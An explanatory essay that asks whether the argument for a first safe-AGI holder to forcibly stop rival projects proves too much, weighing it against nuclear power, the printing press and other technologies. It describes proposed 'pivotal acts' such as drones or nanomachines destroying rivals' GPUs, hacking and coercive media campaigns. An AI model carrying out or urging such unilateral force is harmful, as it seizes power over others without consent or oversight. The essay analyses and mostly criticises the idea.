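# Does the case for forcibly stopping rival AGI projects prove too much about other technologies?

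## What is the proliferation argument, and what does it mean for an argument to prove too much?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Experts disagree about whether anyone is close to building one, and about whether it would threaten human survival or greatly improve human life. Some of those who fear it make the proliferation argument. They reason that unsafe AGI could end humanity and that the ability to build it will spread, so whoever first builds a safe AGI must use it to stop everybody else.

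Critics answer that people could have said much the same about nuclear power, recombinant DNA (the splicing of genes from one organism into another), strong cryptography or the internet. Hardly anyone now thinks that the pioneers of those technologies should have wrecked their rivals' laboratories. If the reasoning implies that they should have, the critics say, it "proves too much" and something in it must be wrong. The strength of this objection depends on the argument's exact claims, which people often state loosely.

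### The argument in three steps

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, wrote the argument out in 2022, having heard it, by his account, from dozens of people. He did so in order to reject it. In paraphrase it runs:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers take extreme care to align it with human values, that is, to make it pursue what people actually want.
2. If the first group to build AGI builds a safe one but lets other AGI projects carry on, one of those projects will probably, sooner or later, build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone.
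3. So the first group, once it trusts its AGI to follow instructions, should use it to build weapons that find and destroy the other projects' hardware.

The weapons Critch mentions include drones carrying small electromagnetic charges, and molecular machines that attack GPUs, the chips on which developers train and run large AI systems. He also counts as force hacking a competitor's computers and deleting the data, flooding the media with machine-written campaigns until the law shuts the competitor down, and making threats. All of these violate, or threaten to violate, other people's property or the norms of public communication, and none of them has to kill anyone. Critch accepts step 1, and he accepts step 2 with the amendment that the world, not the first group, does the allowing. He denies that step 3 follows, mainly because he thinks the leading group could help outsiders regulate the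 technology instead.

He is right that something is missing. Steps 1 and 2 describe what may happen, while step 3 is an instruction to act. Moving from the description to the instruction requires assuming at least that the attack would work, that nothing milder would work, and that the attack would do less harm than it prevents. The assumption about harm looks easy to grant when the harm to be prevented is extinction, which may be why people seldom state it. The assumptions about what would work are much harder to grant. They concern power and politics, and the danger of AGI does not show whether they are true.

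The argument depends heavily on step 2, and the best-known case for that step comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argues that people cannot simply decide not to build AGI, because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He estimates that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. An agreement among the most powerful actors would only delay the deadline, since weaker actors with ever smaller shares of the world's computing power would eventually gain the same capability. Removing the deadline would require halting all progress in both hardware and software, everywhere. Building only a weak AI wouldn't help either, because, like the sponge in Yudkowsky's example, it would be safe but unable to stop anyone else. Yudkowsky does not derive the figures of two years and five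 actors, but his reasoning holds as long as the number of capable actors keeps rising and each newcomer has some real chance of getting it wrong.

He calls what the leader must do in the meantime a "pivotal act", meaning some large task, carried out with the AGI while few others have one, that prevents anyone else from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world. His stock example is "burn all GPUs". He says he does not advocate this and that it slightly overstates the power a real pivotal act would need. He chose it because he thinks every sufficient act lies outside what people can respectably propose, and he can at least deny meaning this one. He also holds that no weak pivotal act exists, because anything able to stop every other AGI project on Earth is powerful enough to be dangerous.

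Alignment researchers also use "pivotal act" more broadly, for any action that decisively improves humanity's long-run prospects. Scanning the brains of fifty researchers and running the copies at ten thousand times normal speed so that they can solve alignment might count, and it would coerce no one. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* criticizes another use of the term, for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. The proliferation argument depends on Yudkowsky's narrower sense, in which one actor stops all the others from building AGI.

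### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The idea that a dangerous capability becomes harder to control as it spreads applies to more than AGI. Nick Bostrom gave it a general form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn one, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. Once a ball is drawn, humanity cannot put it back.

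The hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball, meaning that if technological development continues, it will at some point yield capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three parts. First, states cannot watch people closely enough to reliably prevent individuals and small groups from carrying out even acts that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes. Second, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. Third, human motives vary widely. Many actors pursue money, power or comfort for themselves, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

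Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. This threshold is far lower than Critch's, so a technology could be a black ball by Bostrom's standard and still fail step 1 of the proliferation argument, which is about extinction.

Bostrom's main illustration is a counterfactual he calls "easy nukes". In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction. Making a bomb from it turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough instead. Szilard cannot persuade his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them spreads the secret. If he convinces the American government to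 ban nuclear physics, the physicists who lose their jobs wonder why, and some guess correctly. Government laboratories leak, and scientists abroad discover the method for themselves. In the optimistic version, after a few cities are destroyed, governments try to confiscate glass and batteries, using paid informants, constant raids and on-the-spot execution of anyone who hides them. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can assemble a bomb.

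Ease of use matters so much because the more people are able to use a technology, the more likely it is that at least one of them is willing to. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the undeterrable residual. If the share is exactly one in a million, and is the same among those able to use the technology as among everybody else, then the chance that at least one of *N* people able to use it is willing is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^*N*.

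| People able to use the technology | Expected number willing | Chance that at least one is willing |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | about 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | about 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | over 99.99% |

As equipment gets cheaper and instructions get clearer, the world moves down the table even if no one becomes more wicked. Near the bottom, making people better hardly helps. If ten of ten million able people are willing, halving the residual still leaves five. Bostrom guesses that halving it might cut the risk from easily used technologies by only 5 or 10 percent. The number of willing people needed to devastate civilization depends on what each can do. Bostrom imagines five semi-skilled people working together for a year. If they can produce one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, but if they can produce a pathogen that kills billions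 from a single release, he expects civilization to last only a few years.

AGI doesn't quite fit this picture. Step 2 requires only a careless or overconfident builder, not one who wants a catastrophe, and such people are surely much more common than one in a million. But far fewer groups can build AGI. Even a few projects are enough when mistakes are likely. If five projects each run an independent one-in-five chance (an invented figure) of producing an unsafe AGI, the chance that at least one of them does is about 67 percent. Bostrom mentions a race to superintelligence in a note, and he too attributes it to incentives rather than malice. The leading developer may have to choose between launching before its system is safe and losing the lead to someone who takes bigger risks.

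Bostrom offers less support for the proliferation argument than this similarity might suggest. He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He examines much stronger preventive policing and much stronger global governance as general remedies, but gives no overall verdict on either because he deliberately leaves most of their drawbacks aside. He does say that, as far as the hypothesis goes, it would be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency, which comes close to step 3. But he is describing what would be enough to stabilize the world, and he doesn't recommend that anyone, let alone a company, seek such dominance.

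### Proving too much

An argument proves too much when the same reasoning also leads to conclusions known to be false. In *Proving Too Much* (2013), Scott Alexander gives the example of arguing that nobody should be an atheist because nobody can disprove the existence of God. The same reasoning implies that nobody should disbelieve in Bigfoot.

His readers gave a more everyday example in the comments. A father tells his daughter that her boyfriend is a bad influence because he is a criminal. She replies that Martin Luther King was also a criminal but would not have been a bad influence. The father can then drop the argument, or he can add a premise that separates the cases, such as that the boyfriend robs liquor stores for money, whereas King broke unjust laws to protest them. He can also accept that King would have been a bad influence, which one commenter was half prepared to defend.

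A defender of the proliferation argument has the same options. He can give up the argument, add a premise about something AGI has that the earlier technologies lacked, or accept that somebody should have stopped one or more of those technologies by force. Most defenders will want to add a premise, but the difference it describes has to be relevant. The father's reply works because robbing stores helps to explain why a boyfriend would be a bad influence. If he had said that King never rode a motorcycle, he would have separated the cases equally well but explained nothing. A difference between AGI and nuclear power likewise has to bear on whether force is warranted, which depends on six conditions: severity, spread, defense, consent, power and cost.

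Moti Mizrahi's *On Proving Too Much* says that a critic who makes this charge may mean that one of the argument's premises is false, that the premises support the conclusion only inconclusively, or that the argument's form is invalid. On the false-premise reading, the critic finds a parallel argument with the same valid form and a false conclusion, infers that the parallel has a false premise, and infers from this that the original has one too. The shared form alone doesn't justify that last inference. If we replace "AGI" with "civilian reactor" in Critch's three steps, the conclusion is false, but perhaps only because no reactor accident could exterminate humanity, and we can't infer anything about AGI from that.

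The charge is stronger when aimed at the evidence for the premises. Suppose people in 1946 or 1975 had grounds for predicting catastrophe and unstoppable spread that were about as good as today's grounds for predicting the same of AGI, and the catastrophe did not come. Then such grounds deserve less trust than the people who rely on them give them, even if AGI turns out to be the exception. This is close to what Mizrahi means by inconclusive support. Another of Alexander's commenters noted that the father's argument, read charitably, also offers support of this kind. Criminals are bad influences more often than other people are, so the boyfriend's record is some evidence that he is a bad influence, but it doesn't settle the matter.

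Alexander likes the tactic because it is quick; he says it once let him dismiss a piece of moral philosophy in five seconds. His commenters were warier, with good reason. The charge that an argument proves too much shows that there is a flaw somewhere, but not where. It doesn't work against an opponent who accepts the supposedly absurd conclusion. It can also make an honest answer look evasive, because the right reply is often a fine distinction between two cases, which sounds like an excuse to an impatient audience. The reply "AGI is different" may be true even though it sounds like special pleading.

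### Stopping, forcing, and who does it

The proliferation argument combines three claims: that somebody should stop a technology, that they should stop it by force, and that its first developer should be the one to stop it. People can accept one without accepting the next. Bostrom would discourage research into laser isotope separation, which might make bomb-grade uranium cheaper to produce, but he doesn't call for attacking laboratories. In 2023 Yudkowsky urged governments to shut down all large GPU clusters under multinational agreements, with no exemption for militaries. Under that plan, states would enforce the shutdown, and they would not have to wait for anyone to build a safe AGI.

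Critch thinks that humanity should develop ways of destroying computer hardware quickly, for emergencies such as an AGI loose on the internet or a nation building one recklessly, but he objects to AGI companies planning to do this themselves. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) proposes aiming for a pivotal outcome, a world made safe, through a "pivotal process" in which many companies and states each contribute a part. Critch's example is a worldwide network of electromagnetic emitters that would disable any equipment that appeared to be running a rogue AI. Yudkowsky, commenting on the post, asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer on Earth, and what violence countries would face if they refused to submit to it. These are fair questions. Dividing the work among many companies and states changes who is responsible for the force and may make it more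 legitimate, but the plan still relies on force.

These distinctions limit what a historical comparison can show. If it would have been wrong for the builders of the first reactors to sabotage everyone else's, that counts against letting the first developer decide, but it doesn't settle whether governments should have licensed, inspected or banned reactors. Similarly, evidence that AGI is more dangerous than any earlier technology supports stopping it, but a defender of step 3 still has to show that only force would stop it and that the first developer should be the one to use that force.

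## What would have to be true of another technology for the same argument to apply?

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023), signed by more than a thousand people that month, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked the signatories whether their rationale would have applied to almost any new technology, such as the printing press, radio, airplanes or the internet.

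The rationale he had in mind was that nobody yet knows the implications, terrible people will very likely misuse the technology, and so the responsible course is to wait until we are confident they won't. He challenged signatories who belittled GPT's abilities to say openly that Europe should have paused improving printing presses to avert its religious wars, and that somebody should have paused radio transmitters to prevent Hitler's rise.

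The letter does invite this objection when it says that developers should build powerful AI systems only once "we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable, since no early printer could have met that standard. But the signatories had better answers than Aaronson's summary suggests. The letter also warns of losing control of civilization to nonhuman minds, a risk the printing press did not pose. A footnote lists technologies that society has already held back, including human cloning and changes to the human germline, so a signatory who approves of those restrictions already accepts part of the supposedly absurd conclusion. The pause requested in the letter is also limited. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter*, the institute explains that the pause would not cover all AI research or systems already on the market, and would affect very few developers.

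Aaronson was arguing against a pause by agreement or by law, which is much less drastic than a pivotal act. He exempted Yudkowsky's followers, who can answer that AI differs from every earlier technology because it could become to us what we are to orangutans. He found their position consistent but doubted its premises. He could imagine a story that starts with a GPT-5 training run and ends with the death of his children, but he could as easily imagine one in which the world is saved, and he did not see why the first was a thousand or a million times more likely.

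Yudkowsky's article in TIME called for a worldwide shutdown and asked governments to be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. On April Fool's Day, Matthew Barnett (2023) published a parody, *Shutting down AI is not enough. We need to destroy all technology*, which copies the article's phrasing and extends its demands to sharpened stones and hand axes. In the parody, humanity must forget how to make fire, and governments must cap the calories each person gets and keep lowering the cap in case natural selection goes on making people smarter. The members of any tribe that catches too many gazelles are to be choked one by one with bare hands.

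Barnett is parodying a shutdown by governments, which would involve force but isn't a pivotal act either. The parody also differs from Aaronson's question. In it, hand axes must be eliminated because they might lead, over thousands of years, to new training runs, and nobody claims they are dangerous in themselves. Barnett mocks the idea that any reduction in the risk, however small, justifies any sacrifice. One commenter, Portia, made the point seriously, objecting to reasoning in which the horrifying scenario always outweighs everything else, however low or uncertain its probability.

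### Six conditions

Neither critic was discussing the first holder of a safe AGI, but their question also applies to the proliferation argument. To answer it, we need to know what must be true of a technology for the argument to support stopping it by force.

| Condition | What must be true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | The technology could do unrecoverable harm: nobody is left to repair it, or the survivors cannot undo it | Even the worst accident or attack leaves people able to rebuild |
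| Spread | Others will soon have it, whether or not the first holder helps them | The materials or skills stay scarce for decades |
| Defense | Protection cannot keep up with the danger | Countermeasures contain the harm |
| Consent | Law and agreement cannot stop the danger in time | Governments or developers hold back without being attacked |
| Power | The first holder can stop the rest | Rivals are too numerous, too well hidden or too well armed |
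| Cost | Stopping them by force costs less than it saves | The benefits lost and the damage done by force outweigh the risk removed |

Severity is the first step of Critch's argument, and spread and defense make up most of the second. The third step depends on assumptions about consent, power and cost that are missing from the argument.

The argument also requires that defenses against the technology be inadequate, which is easy to overlook because the technology's spread can seem like reason enough to stop it. A commenter on Critch's post, *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), asked why a leading project with a safe AI could not simply make society more resilient, for example by deploying vaccines against engineered viruses or deterring attackers. The commenter later granted that attackers often have the advantage, but pointed out that a defender who starts far ahead and keeps growing can withstand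 some disadvantage. The commenter also conceded that a cautious project might not stay ahead, because caution takes time and money.

The dispute over consent is mostly about how easily governments can be persuaded. Critch expects that a company nearing AGI could win over influential outsiders by showing them what its systems can do. Another commenter replied that people who favor pivotal acts have usually considered this and are much more pessimistic about it, and that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that regulation can prevent a new invention much more easily than the spread of an existing one, because copiers already have the designs and can see the benefits. If so, the proliferation argument concerns consent at an unfavorable time, after somebody has already built an AGI. Failure to get consent then would not show that law could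 not have worked earlier.

If danger and likely spread were enough to justify forcibly stopping a technology, the argument would apply to nearly every useful dual-use technology. Nearly all of them are dangerous in somebody's hands, and nearly all spread because they are useful. Airplanes meet both conditions, since they have been used to bomb cities and dozens of countries soon had them. Chemistry, metalworking and fire do too, as do radio and the printing press if we count their use for propaganda.

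The argument requires all six conditions, so failing one is enough to exclude a technology, and airplanes and the printing press each fail several. The airplanes of 1910 could not have left the world without people to rebuild it, air defenses improved along with bombers, and states made rules for their airspace. The Wright brothers had no means of stopping the French from building airplanes, and a world without aviation would have lost a great deal. The printing press fails the conditions on severity, on the power to stop rivals and, most clearly, on how much the world would lose without the technology.

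Requiring all six conditions protects the argument from Aaronson's examples, but it also makes the argument harder to establish. If a defender were 80 percent sure of each condition, and the conditions were independent, the chance that all six hold would be only about 26 percent. The conditions are not independent, because a technology that spreads fast is also harder to stop by law or by force, so the figure only illustrates how someone could find each step fairly plausible and still have little reason to believe the conclusion.

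### The decision rule

The last condition, cost, is a comparison that we can write down. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if nobody uses force, after law, agreement and defense have done what they can. Let *r* be the share of that chance that force would remove, *L* the loss if the catastrophe happens, *B* the benefits forgone by stopping the technology, and *F* the cost of using force, including the risk of war. Without force the expected loss is *pL*. With force it is *p*(1 − *r*)*L* + *B* + *F*. Force is the better choice when the second sum is smaller than the first, which simplifies to

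*p* × *r* × *L* > *B* + *F*.

Spread raises *p*, defense and consent lower it, severity sets *L*, and power sets *r*. With the invented values *L* = 10,000, *r* = 0.5, *B* = 100 and *F* = 50, *p* must exceed (100 + 50) / (0.5 × 10,000), or 3 percent. Changing one value at a time shows how much this threshold depends on each.

| Change | *p* must exceed |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| *L* falls to 1,000 | 30% |
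| *r* falls to 0.05 | 30% |
| *B* rises to 2,000 | 41% |
| *F* rises to 5,000 | 102%, so force is never worthwhile |
| *L* rises to 1,000,000 | 0.03% |

An attack that mostly fails (low *r*) is as hard to justify as one against a technology a tenth as harmful. An attack that starts a large war may be impossible to justify at any level of risk, even if the catastrophe it aims to prevent is twice as bad as the war.

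People argue about AI in these terms, though seldom with the formula. In the comments on *Pausing AI developments isn't enough*, a forum post quoting Yudkowsky's TIME article, one reader put the risk of ruin at about 1 percent. The reader wrote that nearly everyone would call the proposals deranged at that level of risk, but everyone would support them at 50 percent or more. Another replied that 1 percent of eight billion people is 80 million, enough to justify several decades of safety research. A third pointed out that anyone who thinks only AGI can cure aging would expect a thirty-year ban to mean between 1.9 and 3.8 billion deaths.

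Suppose a ban costs nothing to enforce and removes all the risk, and extinction means eight billion deaths. Under the rule, *p* must then exceed 24 percent on the lower estimate of deaths from aging and 48 percent on the higher one, which is close to the first reader's 50 percent. These thresholds rely on a very hopeful view of what AGI would do for medicine and ignore everyone whose birth extinction would prevent. Counting them makes *L* far larger and the threshold far lower.

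If *L* is infinite, the threshold disappears. The left side of the inequality is then infinite for any *p* above zero, provided force removes some of the risk, and no finite *B* or *F* can outweigh it. The same argument would justify forcibly stopping printing presses and hand axes, because nobody can prove that the chance of either leading to extinction is exactly zero. An argument for stopping AGI that treats the loss as infinite therefore proves too much, and Barnett's parody describes its consequences accurately. Such an argument also gives no guidance, because an attack on rival projects has some chance of causing extinction itself, and we cannot use the rule to compare one infinite loss with another.

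Bostrom came close to this difficulty in *Existential Risks* (2002), where he proposed maximizing the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster. Anyone who followed this rule without exception would also have to accept any smaller harm in exchange for any reduction in the risk. Bostrom called it a rule of thumb and said that other moral aims exist. A defender of force against AGI needs the same restraint, and in practice must name a finite *L* and accept that some risks are too small to act on.

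A critic who cites the printing press may therefore be disputing either the size of the risk or the rule for acting on it. Richard Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, complains that when other philosophers confidently dismiss AI risk, they usually don't make clear which of the two they dispute. The parody is about the rule, though Aaronson's own doubts are mainly about *p*.

The argument also depends on *B*, which people who fear AGI tend to estimate low. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the companion website to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that in many cases governments regulate technology far too much. They add that a ban on advanced AI research could leave today's chatbots and self-driving cars alone, and a ban that narrow would give up fewer benefits. Michael Nielsen draws a similar line in *Notes on the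 Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023). He writes that we may ban leaded gasoline or asbestos but do not ban the basic research behind such discoveries, though Bostrom's hypothesis has led him to doubt whether science should stay that open forever.

*AI risks are not fundamentally unique* argues that a ban on AI cannot stay narrow. It says that if AI comes to drive most economic growth, pausing it now is like pausing electricity in 1880, when electricity was one technology among many but most later progress depended on it. Barnett also makes the benefits central to his serious case, which in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026) rests on faster medicine and greater prosperity for billions of people now alive. In the invented example, raising *B* from 100 to 2,000 lifts the threshold from 3 to 41 percent. That is a real reply to anyone who puts the risk at 10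 percent, but it has little force against Yudkowsky, who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain on the present course and expects no benefits from an AGI that kills everybody.

### Were the conditions added to save the argument?

A reader may suspect that the last four conditions were added only to exempt the printing press, which met the first two. In *But AI is Different*, the pseudonymous AgentMa (2026) accuses people who worry about AI of doing this habitually, and calls it "disanalogy on demand". If someone observes that people have controlled coerced populations for millennia, they answer that a superintelligence would be more capable and more alien. If someone observes that no AI company has dismissed its programmers to buy more computing power, they answer that a slightly better system would get around today's limits. AgentMa concludes that no precedent can ever count against the premise,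 because the imagined system can always differ in whatever way the argument requires.

The dates are evidence against the charge, at least as it applies to the conditions themselves. Twenty years before Critch wrote out his three steps, Bostrom's *Existential Risks* made a case for using force over advanced nanotechnology. He imagined tiny self-replicating machines that could destroy the biosphere, other laboratories about to be able to make them, and no defense that was as easy to build. States would first try regulation and persuasion. If a nation still refused, a powerful state or coalition would have to use force, no more than necessary, and perhaps compensate that nation's people. His argument includes the conditions of severity, spread, defense and consent, and at least part of cost. He more or less assumed the condition of power by giving the job to a state or coalition strong enough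 to do it.

In the same paper, he wanted superintelligence to arrive early. He acknowledged its dangers but thought it would help against other risks, including nanotechnology. So he can hardly have chosen his conditions to single out AI as the technology to stop.

He did not weigh the benefits that the world would forgo, so that part of the cost condition is new. But it makes force against AGI harder to justify, as do the consent and power conditions, which the three-step version leaves out. The conditions also resemble much older requirements that just war theorists place on going to war: that force be a last resort, have a reasonable chance of success, and not do more harm than it prevents. For both reasons, the conditions are unlikely to have been invented to help the proliferation argument.

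AgentMa's complaint is stronger against the way people apply the conditions. The condition about defense is an example. If defenders turn out to repair software faster than attackers can break it, and the reply is that a sufficiently clever AGI would find another way in, then no observation could show that the condition fails. A commenter, Vivek S, offered a partial answer, arguing that there was never a clear way for electricity or television to automate all intellectual work, but there is for AI. A claimed difference is more credible when it comes with a mechanism than when it rests only on the word "superintelligence". Still, a mechanism can be wrong, and anyone who says that AGI meets all six conditions ought to be able to say beforehand what would change their mind about each.

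## Would the argument have justified stopping civilian nuclear power?

Civilian nuclear power comes closer to fitting the proliferation argument than the other technologies that the argument's critics often cite. People have feared it because a reactor can melt down and scatter radioactive material, and because a country that runs reactors acquires much of what it needs to build a bomb. A meltdown can ruin a region but leaves the rest of the world able to help, so any case for stopping other countries' reactors by force has to rest mainly on the risk that they will help those countries build nuclear weapons.

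### From reactor fuel to bomb material

The Acheson-Lilienthal report, a 1946 US government study of international control of the atom, concluded that nuclear weapons and nuclear power need the same industry and technology. The overlap is greatest in enrichment and reprocessing, which both yield material for a nuclear explosion.

Most power reactors need uranium with a larger share of the isotope uranium-235 than natural uranium has. Enrichment raises that share from 0.7 percent to a few percent for fuel, and can raise it to the roughly 90 percent that a weapon needs. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann notes in his 2008 dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, that a country able to make fuel will not find weapon-grade uranium much harder to make. A rough count of atoms shows why. About 7 of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235. Removing 800 of the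 other atoms leaves 7 in 200, or 3.5 percent, which is enough for reactor fuel. Removing another 192 leaves 7 in 8, or about 88 percent. By the time a plant has made fuel, it has removed about four-fifths of the atoms it would have to remove for a bomb.

Plutonium forms in uranium fuel while a reactor runs, and reprocessing separates it chemically from the spent fuel. Operators may reprocess fuel for peaceful reasons, to reduce waste and reuse the plutonium in reactors, but the plutonium can also be used in a bomb. According to Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), even light water reactors, the most common kind, produce plutonium usable in weapons, though some other designs are better suited to producing it.

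Smaller parts can be just as ambiguous. Hospitals break up kidney stones with a machine whose high-precision electronic switch can also detonate a nuclear weapon. By Fuhrmann's account, Iraq bought several of these machines in 1998, along with 120 extra switches as "spare parts". A UN embargo allowed the machines as medical equipment, and Germany authorized their export, but the switches never arrived.

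A country with an ordinary power station is still a long way from having a bomb. It can buy fuel from abroad instead of enriching uranium itself, and it doesn't have to reprocess the spent fuel. Enrichment and reprocessing make little economic sense for a country with only a few reactors, so a government that insists on them attracts suspicion. This made it possible to restrict the most dangerous parts of the technology without stopping the rest.

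### Atoms for Peace

The United States at first kept its nuclear knowledge secret. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, it proposed that an international body control all dangerous nuclear activities, but the Soviet Union refused. By late 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain had both tested weapons, and President Dwight Eisenhower made a less ambitious proposal in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly. He asked the nuclear states to contribute uranium and other fissile material to an international agency, which would find peaceful uses for it in medicine, agriculture and electricity. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and inspects their facilities to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons.

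The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, made this exchange of access for inspection a general rule. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. They also accept IAEA safeguards, meaning inspections and material accounting, on all their peaceful nuclear activities under Article III. They keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology under Article IV, and the other parties agree to help them obtain it. That right can extend to enrichment and reprocessing, so a government can build much of what it needs for a bomb without breaking the treaty. Some analysts call this a giant loophole, and Miller names Iran as the latest country to have used it.

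Atoms for Peace is nearly the opposite of what the proliferation argument recommends. The United States, the leading nuclear power, offered the technology to countries that would accept limits on its use, rather than trying to destroy everyone else's. Some writers want a similar bargain for AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes a proposal called "Chips for Peace", in which participating states would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits and restrict the supply of essential inputs to states that stay out. She also reports a less encouraging explanation of the NPT's success, that the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

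India showed how weak a promise of peaceful use could be. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply it with a research reactor, and the United States provided heavy water to run it. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes but had not agreed to international inspection. It separated plutonium from the spent fuel, and in May 1974 it exploded a device under the Rajasthan desert. India, which had not signed the NPT, called this a peaceful nuclear explosion. Canada rejected that description and ended its nuclear cooperation with India two years later.

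The countries that exported nuclear technology then agreed on common rules, through what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. During the 1970s the United States stopped proposed sales of enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, or at least secured tighter safeguards. From 1978 it would export only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, and the suppliers' group adopted the same rule in 1992. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* describes later agreements that went further, in which the United Arab Emirates in 2009, and then Taiwan, gave up making nuclear fuel altogether. But governments also made exceptions for friendly countries. In 2005 the United States, partly because it wanted a counterweight to China, agreed to sell fuel and reactor parts to India, which had not signed the NPT and by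 then had a nuclear arsenal.

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 countries had them. More than sixty years later, nine do: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built a few weapons and dismantled them. Kennedy was warning of what might happen if efforts at control failed, so the lower number doesn't show that he was wrong. Miller suggests that the long-standing prediction that reactors would spread the bomb did not come true partly because the officials who believed it set up inspections and export rules.

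### Do power programs lead to weapons?

Political scientists disagree about how much reactors contributed to nuclear proliferation. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) compiled data on more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start a weapons program and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. This held even for help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. He argues that this happens because cooperation spreads equipment and knowledge that can be used for weapons, and creates a nuclear bureaucracy that may later push for them.

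For each country and year from 1954 to 2000, Miller recorded whether a power reactor was operating or under construction, and whether the country began pursuing nuclear weapons the following year. He counted only serious steps as pursuit, such as a cabinet-level decision or work on technology that has no other use. He also compared how weapons programs ended and how the United States responded to them.

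| What Miller compared | With a power program | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of starting a weapons program (reactor operating) | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| Yearly chance of starting a weapons program (reactor operating or under construction) | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Weapons programs that produced a bomb | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| US intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons program | 14.8% | 51.5% |
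| Years of pursuing weapons in which the country faced US sanctions | 29% | 8.9% |

On the broader definition, countries with nuclear power programs were more than twice as likely to start pursuing nuclear weapons as those without. But the percentages imply only about fifteen decisions to pursue them, four of which were in countries with a power program. One of the four was Iran, whose reactor project was dormant at the time, and excluding it weakens the association considerably.

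Countries that build reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, which also makes bombs easier to build. Miller ran nine statistical models, most of which adjusted for these differences, and he could not distinguish the effect of a nuclear power program from zero in any of them. The estimate was negative in seven. With the broader definition, and after adjusting for wealth and industry, a power program was estimated to raise the odds of pursuing weapons by 40 percent, whereas industrial capacity multiplied them by about seven. Miller acknowledges that his tests have limited statistical power, and with so few cases they could miss a real effect of 40 percent. His results are good evidence against a very large effect, but weaker evidence that there is none.

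He gives two reasons why power programs might discourage weapons. The first is that they attract the attention of foreign intelligence agencies, though these agencies also exaggerated a country's progress more often when it had a power program (in 48 percent of assessments, against 15 percent when it did not). The second is that a country with a power program has more to lose from sanctions. At a 1977 meeting, most Taiwanese officials said Taiwan must accept American demands about its nuclear program, because nuclear plants would soon supply half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. In the 1940s Sweden had planned a power program that would also lay the groundwork for a bomb, but by the 1960s it was relying on American technology and materials, which made a bomb much harder to pursue.

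A government that wants to avoid such pressure can pursue a bomb without building power stations. Israel and North Korea secretly built reactors for plutonium, and Iraq acquired enrichment technology largely unnoticed in the 1980s. So even a complete halt to nuclear power would have left routes to the bomb open, and the countries that took them would have had no power-station fuel supply for others to cut off.

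The two sets of findings conflict less than the titles suggest. Fuhrmann's agreements cover research reactors and training, which Miller leaves out, and more than twenty of the countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements about nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. The Canadian reactor behind India's test was a research reactor, so it is more relevant to Fuhrmann's claim than to Miller's. Fuhrmann also found in his dissertation that suppliers favor their allies and countries that share their enemies, and that states already pursuing weapons were more likely than others to receive nuclear technology, so some of the countries that received help and then sought the bomb may have wanted it from the start.

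I find it plausible that scientific help makes a weapons program somewhat easier, while dependence on imported fuel makes it riskier. That would support restricting what suppliers sell much more than it would support destroying power stations.

### The price of holding back

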